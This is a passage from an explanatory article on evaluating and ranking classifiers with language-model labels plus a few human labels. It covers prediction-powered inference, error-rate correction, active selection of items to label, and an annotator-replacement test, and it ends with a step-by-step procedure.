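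Fernández-Barrios and colleagues measured how many extra labels were needed for 3,200 pairs of classifiers on tasks such as detecting malware and predicting diabetes, with 500 items per task. The two classifiers disagreed on about 55 items on average. With the best method tested for choosing which of the items they agreed on to label next, it took 121 labels in total to be certain which classifier had the higher F1. It took 75 if the user would accept a classifier whose F1 was at most 0.01 below the other's. These figures apply to ordinary F1 with two classes and assume that the human labels are correct. The method doesn't cover macro-F1.

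Scores that use a classifier's confidence can require far more human labels. A platform might let a classifier decide the comments it is most confident about and send the rest to moderators. Kuboyama studied a score for this, AUGRC, which penalises errors more heavily when the classifier was more confident. Two classifiers with identical predictions can have different scores, because ordering those predictions by confidence gives a different ranking for each classifier. Labelling the disagreement items settled none of the 108 comparisons by AUGRC.

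Kuboyama also calculated how many labels it takes to certify the winner, meaning that no possible values of the remaining labels could change it. Even someone who knew every label in advance, and revealed only the most useful ones, would have needed 56–57% of them on average. In 96 of the 108 comparisons, one could tell from the predictions and confidence rankings alone that labelling 20% of the items could not certify the winner.

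Ten further tests each compared three ways of measuring one classifier's confidence on 10,000 images. With a practical labelling order, certifying the best took 68–91% of the labels, or 50–67% if a loss of 0.0005 in AUGRC was accepted. Adding a rival can also increase the number of labels needed. In one test, certifying the winner took at least 3,949 labels against one rival and 3,109 against the other, but about 6,690 against both.

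This is the price of certainty about one fixed test set. An estimate with a margin of error needs fewer labels.

### Correcting scores with a random sample

People who want the scores themselves, as well as the order, can combine many model labels with a few human ones. The method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It measures how far off the model labels are on a small random sample that people have also labelled, and then corrects the scores on the rest. For each comment, let $s$ be 1 if the classifier's prediction matches the human label and 0 if not, and let $\tilde s$ be the same for the model label. With $N$ comments that have only model labels and $n$ that have both, the estimated accuracy is

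$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

The first term is the accuracy measured against the language model's labels, and the second is the correction. In another invented example, people label a random 500 of 10,000 comments.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by model labels, 9,500 comments | 79% | 80% |
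| Accuracy by model labels, the other 500 | 80% | 81% |
| Accuracy by human labels, the same 500 | 86% | 83% |
| Correction | +6 points | +2 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 85% | 82% |

The model labels put B first, and the correction puts A first.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model labels are, as long as the 500 comments are a random sample of the whole set. On average, the first term equals accuracy by model labels, and the second equals accuracy by human labels minus accuracy by model labels. Adding them cancels the model-label parts and leaves accuracy by human labels.

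Bad labels make the estimate noisier instead. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s - s)}{n}$$

If the model labels are wrong on 80 of the 500 comments, A's corrected accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points. Using only the 500 human labels gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so adding the model labels makes the estimate less precise.

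An improved version, PPI++, avoids this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, with the weight that minimises the variance. In the example, the PPI estimate gets a weight of 0.37, A's estimated accuracy is 85.6%, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. This is about as precise as an estimate from 620 human labels alone, though it uses only 500. If the model labels were useless, the best weight would be zero. Because the weight has to be estimated, PPI++ can still do worse than human labels alone when the sample is small. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* proposes a version that is guaranteed to do no worse, even with small samples.

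### Why the savings are small

Dorner and colleagues, who showed that an annotating model can reverse the order of classifiers better than itself, also worked out how much a correction can save. With a random sample of human labels, no unbiased method can make $n$ of them worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$. More model labels can't raise this limit. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.20, so the 500 human labels could be worth at most 625.

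If the annotating model is no more accurate than the classifier, and at least as good as a coin toss, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the model's labels can at most double the value of the human labels. If the classifier is also right wherever the annotating model is right, the increase is at most 12.5%. High agreement with the human verdicts doesn't guarantee a benefit, because labels that marked all of A's predictions as correct would agree 86% of the time and contain no information about where A goes wrong.

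Dorner and colleagues mostly measured savings below this limit. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the savings were often well below a factor of two and exceeded it only when leading models provided labels to evaluate the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test, the savings sometimes came close to two. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they stayed below two even when the strongest model tested provided labels for the weakest. Using the annotating model's probability for each answer, instead of only its top choice, consistently increased the savings and raised the factor slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the annotator.

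The authors name several exceptions:

- An annotating model that makes fewer mistakes than the classifier has a higher limit. If it makes half as many, the limit is four.
- Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, and some tasks have enough data to train a specialised evaluator.
- Developers often deploy weak, cheap models, and a strong annotating model can save more when evaluating those.
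- The limit assumes random sampling. Dividing the items into groups might do better, although on MMLU's 57 subjects the factor within a subject rarely exceeded two.

The first exception may matter more now than it did in 2024, because current language models are much better than many of the small classifiers that companies run, though that may not hold for hate speech.

The last exception matters most for rankings. To order classifiers by accuracy, labeling the comments on which they disagree helps far more than correcting a random sample. In the example with 10,000 comments, suppose A and B disagree on 45 of the random 500. People agree with A on 30 of the 45, and the language model's labels are right on only 25. Those labels then improve the estimate of the accuracy gap between A and B by only as much as fewer than ten extra human labels would, and its standard error is 1.3 points. If people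 instead label 500 of the roughly 900 comments in the full set on which A and B disagree, the standard error is about 0.4 points.

PPI can also be tuned to estimate the gap between two classifiers directly. But Dorner and colleagues warn that this gives a classifier a different score in each comparison, so the results may not form a consistent ranking. For example, A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

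### Rankings made with corrected scores

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, tested PPI by ranking five ResNet image classifiers of different sizes by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers counted as tied if their confidence intervals overlapped. Rankings from PPI++ matched the true ranking much better than those from human labels alone, partly because narrower intervals produced fewer ties. With PPI++, a small sample of human labels was as informative as a sample about 50% larger used alone, and the gain was 29% with 10,000 human labels.

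That experiment used each classifier's confidence in its own prediction instead of a label from a separate model, so it shows that the correction works but provides little evidence about language models. An experiment on seven models that predict the effects of protein mutations is more relevant, because a separate model supplied the labels. PPI++ again increased the effective number of real measurements by about 50%, while plain PPI did worse than using the real measurements alone. When Boyeau and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the gain was 20–25%. All these gains are below the factor of two.

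They also tested a non-random human-labelled sample, which favoured images likely to belong to one particular class. Intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 90% of the time did so 50% of the time with 50 labels and only 16% of the time with 500, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. Weighting each image to correct for its over- or under-representation brought the figure back up to 91–94%. Human labels collected only for disagreement items therefore can't go into a PPI estimate without such weights.

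### Correcting with known error rates

Another approach treats the model labels like an imperfect medical test. Let $t$ be the share of a classifier's correct predictions that the model labels mark as correct, and $f$ the share of its wrong predictions that they also mark as correct. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = f + (t - f) \times \text{true accuracy}$$

Solving for true accuracy gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

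$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - f}{t - f}$$

In the sample of 500, the language model's labels count 375 of A's 430 correct predictions as correct, along with 25 of its 70 wrong ones, so $t$ is 87.2% and $f$ is 35.7%. Correcting for these rates raises A's measured accuracy from 79% to 84.1%. For B, $t$ is 89.2% and $f$ is 41.2%, and the correction raises its measured accuracy from 80% to 80.9%. This restores the correct order, with A above B.

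The formula can correct a ranking only if each classifier has its own two rates. As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, using the same rates for every classifier rescales all the scores in the same way and leaves them in the order the model labels gave. With A's rates, for example, B's accuracy comes out at 86.0%, ahead of A again. The same human-labelled comments can be used to estimate the rates for every classifier, but a new classifier needs new rates, even when its measured accuracy is close to that of an earlier one.

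Suppose a third classifier was trained on the annotating model's labels and has a true accuracy of 83%. It shares many of the labels' mistakes, so its $t$ is 90% and its $f$ is 60%, which gives a measured accuracy of 84.9%. Correcting this figure with A's $t$ and $f$ would give 95.5%.

Per-class rates, such as the annotating model's sensitivity and specificity, are safer to reuse. With these rates, the equations of Menon and colleagues can recover the classifiers' ranking by accuracy, but only if the label errors are independent of the classifiers' errors.

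With few human labels, estimates of $t$ and $f$ are noisy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise with constrained maximum likelihood. The method picks the accuracy and error rates that best fit all the labels together, while keeping each error rate within a 75% credible interval computed from the human-labelled sample. This adds a small bias but reduces variance.

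In one of their tests, they estimated the error rate of a small language model that classified toxic comments, using labels from Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++. A version that allowed the error rate to vary with the annotating model's confidence lowered it by up to about 23%, and by just over 30% in a test on unsafe chatbot answers. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

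Shen and colleagues evaluated one system at a time and took both samples from that same system. They prove that if the assumed label error rates are wrong, collecting more data does not remove the bias. For a good classifier, it matters most to know how often the labels mark correct predictions as wrong. If the classifier is 90% accurate, a one-point error in that rate causes nine times as much bias as the same error in the rate for wrong predictions. Using one classifier's rates to constrain another's would therefore be risky for a ranking, even with plenty of data.

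### Choosing which items to label

When there are many candidates and the goal is to find the best one, it pays to choose items one at a time. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, present a method called Select-LLM, which works as follows:

1. Give every candidate the same probability of being the best.
2. Find the item on which two candidates, drawn at random according to these probabilities, are most likely to give different answers.
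3. Have a person label it, and raise the probability of the candidates whose answers match.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose classifiers A, B and C currently have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% of being the best. An item on which A disagrees with the other two gets a value of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and an item on which only C differs gets 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The person labels the first item because A and B, the two likely winners, disagree on it.

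In tests with 156 models and 23 data sets, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the best competing method to reliably find the best model. Most of the tasks involved writing or answering questions, but one was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On that task, Select-LLM needed 59% fewer labels to find a model within 1% of the best. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) describes an earlier method for trained classifiers, which needed 72% to 75% fewer labels than the best competing method to find a near-best classifier for the MRPC data set.

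These percentages compare one label-saving method with another, so they can't be used to estimate how many labels a new task would need. Select-LLM also has no rule for when to stop labeling. Durmazkeser and colleagues could tell when it had found the best model because they already had all the labels, which a user wouldn't have. Select-LLM looks for the best model and may label almost no examples that separate the weaker ones, so it isn't suited to checking a whole leaderboard.

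Kuboyama's stopping test would be a useful addition for accuracy. After each label, it checks whether the remaining labels could still change the winner, and it is valid however the items were chosen.

### Passing a test for annotators

Researchers sometimes justify using a language model's labels by testing whether the model could replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs only 50 to 100 items and at least three people. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person match the remaining people on each item. The model "wins" against the person if the share of items on which it does at least as well is significantly higher than the person's share minus a discount, which reflects that the model is cheaper. The suggested discount is 10 percentage points when the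 people are crowd workers and 20 when they are experts. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

On nine of ten data sets, at least one language model passed with at least one way of prompting it. A pass is good evidence that the model's labels are about as close to the group's as one more person's would be, allowing for the discount. This standard is sensible for many uses of labels, and stricter than reporting a kappa and describing it as high.

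Passing the test doesn't certify a ranking, because the test doesn't involve the classifiers. In the first example, A and B disagreed on 8% of comments, so a test with 100 items would contain about eight that affect their order. The language model could get most of those wrong and still pass easily. The test's discount is also much larger than the gap between most leading classifiers. A pass also doesn't show whether the language model shares more mistakes with B than with A.

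Failing the test doesn't prove a ranking is wrong, either, because the errors may be independent. Calderon and colleagues note that a model is less likely to pass when the human labelers disagree a lot with each other, which is common for hate speech.

### A procedure

For a ranking by accuracy, the following steps use human labels where they matter most.

1. Score all the classifiers with the model labels, and list the items on which each pair disagrees. Don't trust any pair in which one classifier learned from the annotating model's labels, or is built on the same model, until people have checked it.
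2. For each pair with a wide gap that matters to the decision, have people label 50 randomly chosen disagreement items. If they agree with the leader on 35 or more, accept the order. One label often serves several pairs.
3. For the leading group, have people label every item on which any two of its members disagree. If a difference still isn't significant after allowing for the number of pairs, call the two classifiers tied and choose between them on cost or speed.
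4. If the scores themselves matter, or the ranking uses F1, have people label a separate random sample of a few hundred items. Apply PPI++ to accuracy, with a separate correction for each classifier. For F1, start with the scores from this sample and label more items if the leaders are close.
5. Report how many human labels there were and how the items were chosen, which pairs people confirmed, reversed or left undecided, and how often the model labels were right on the disagreement items. Give the name and version of the annotating model and its full prompt, so that others can repeat the check when either changes.
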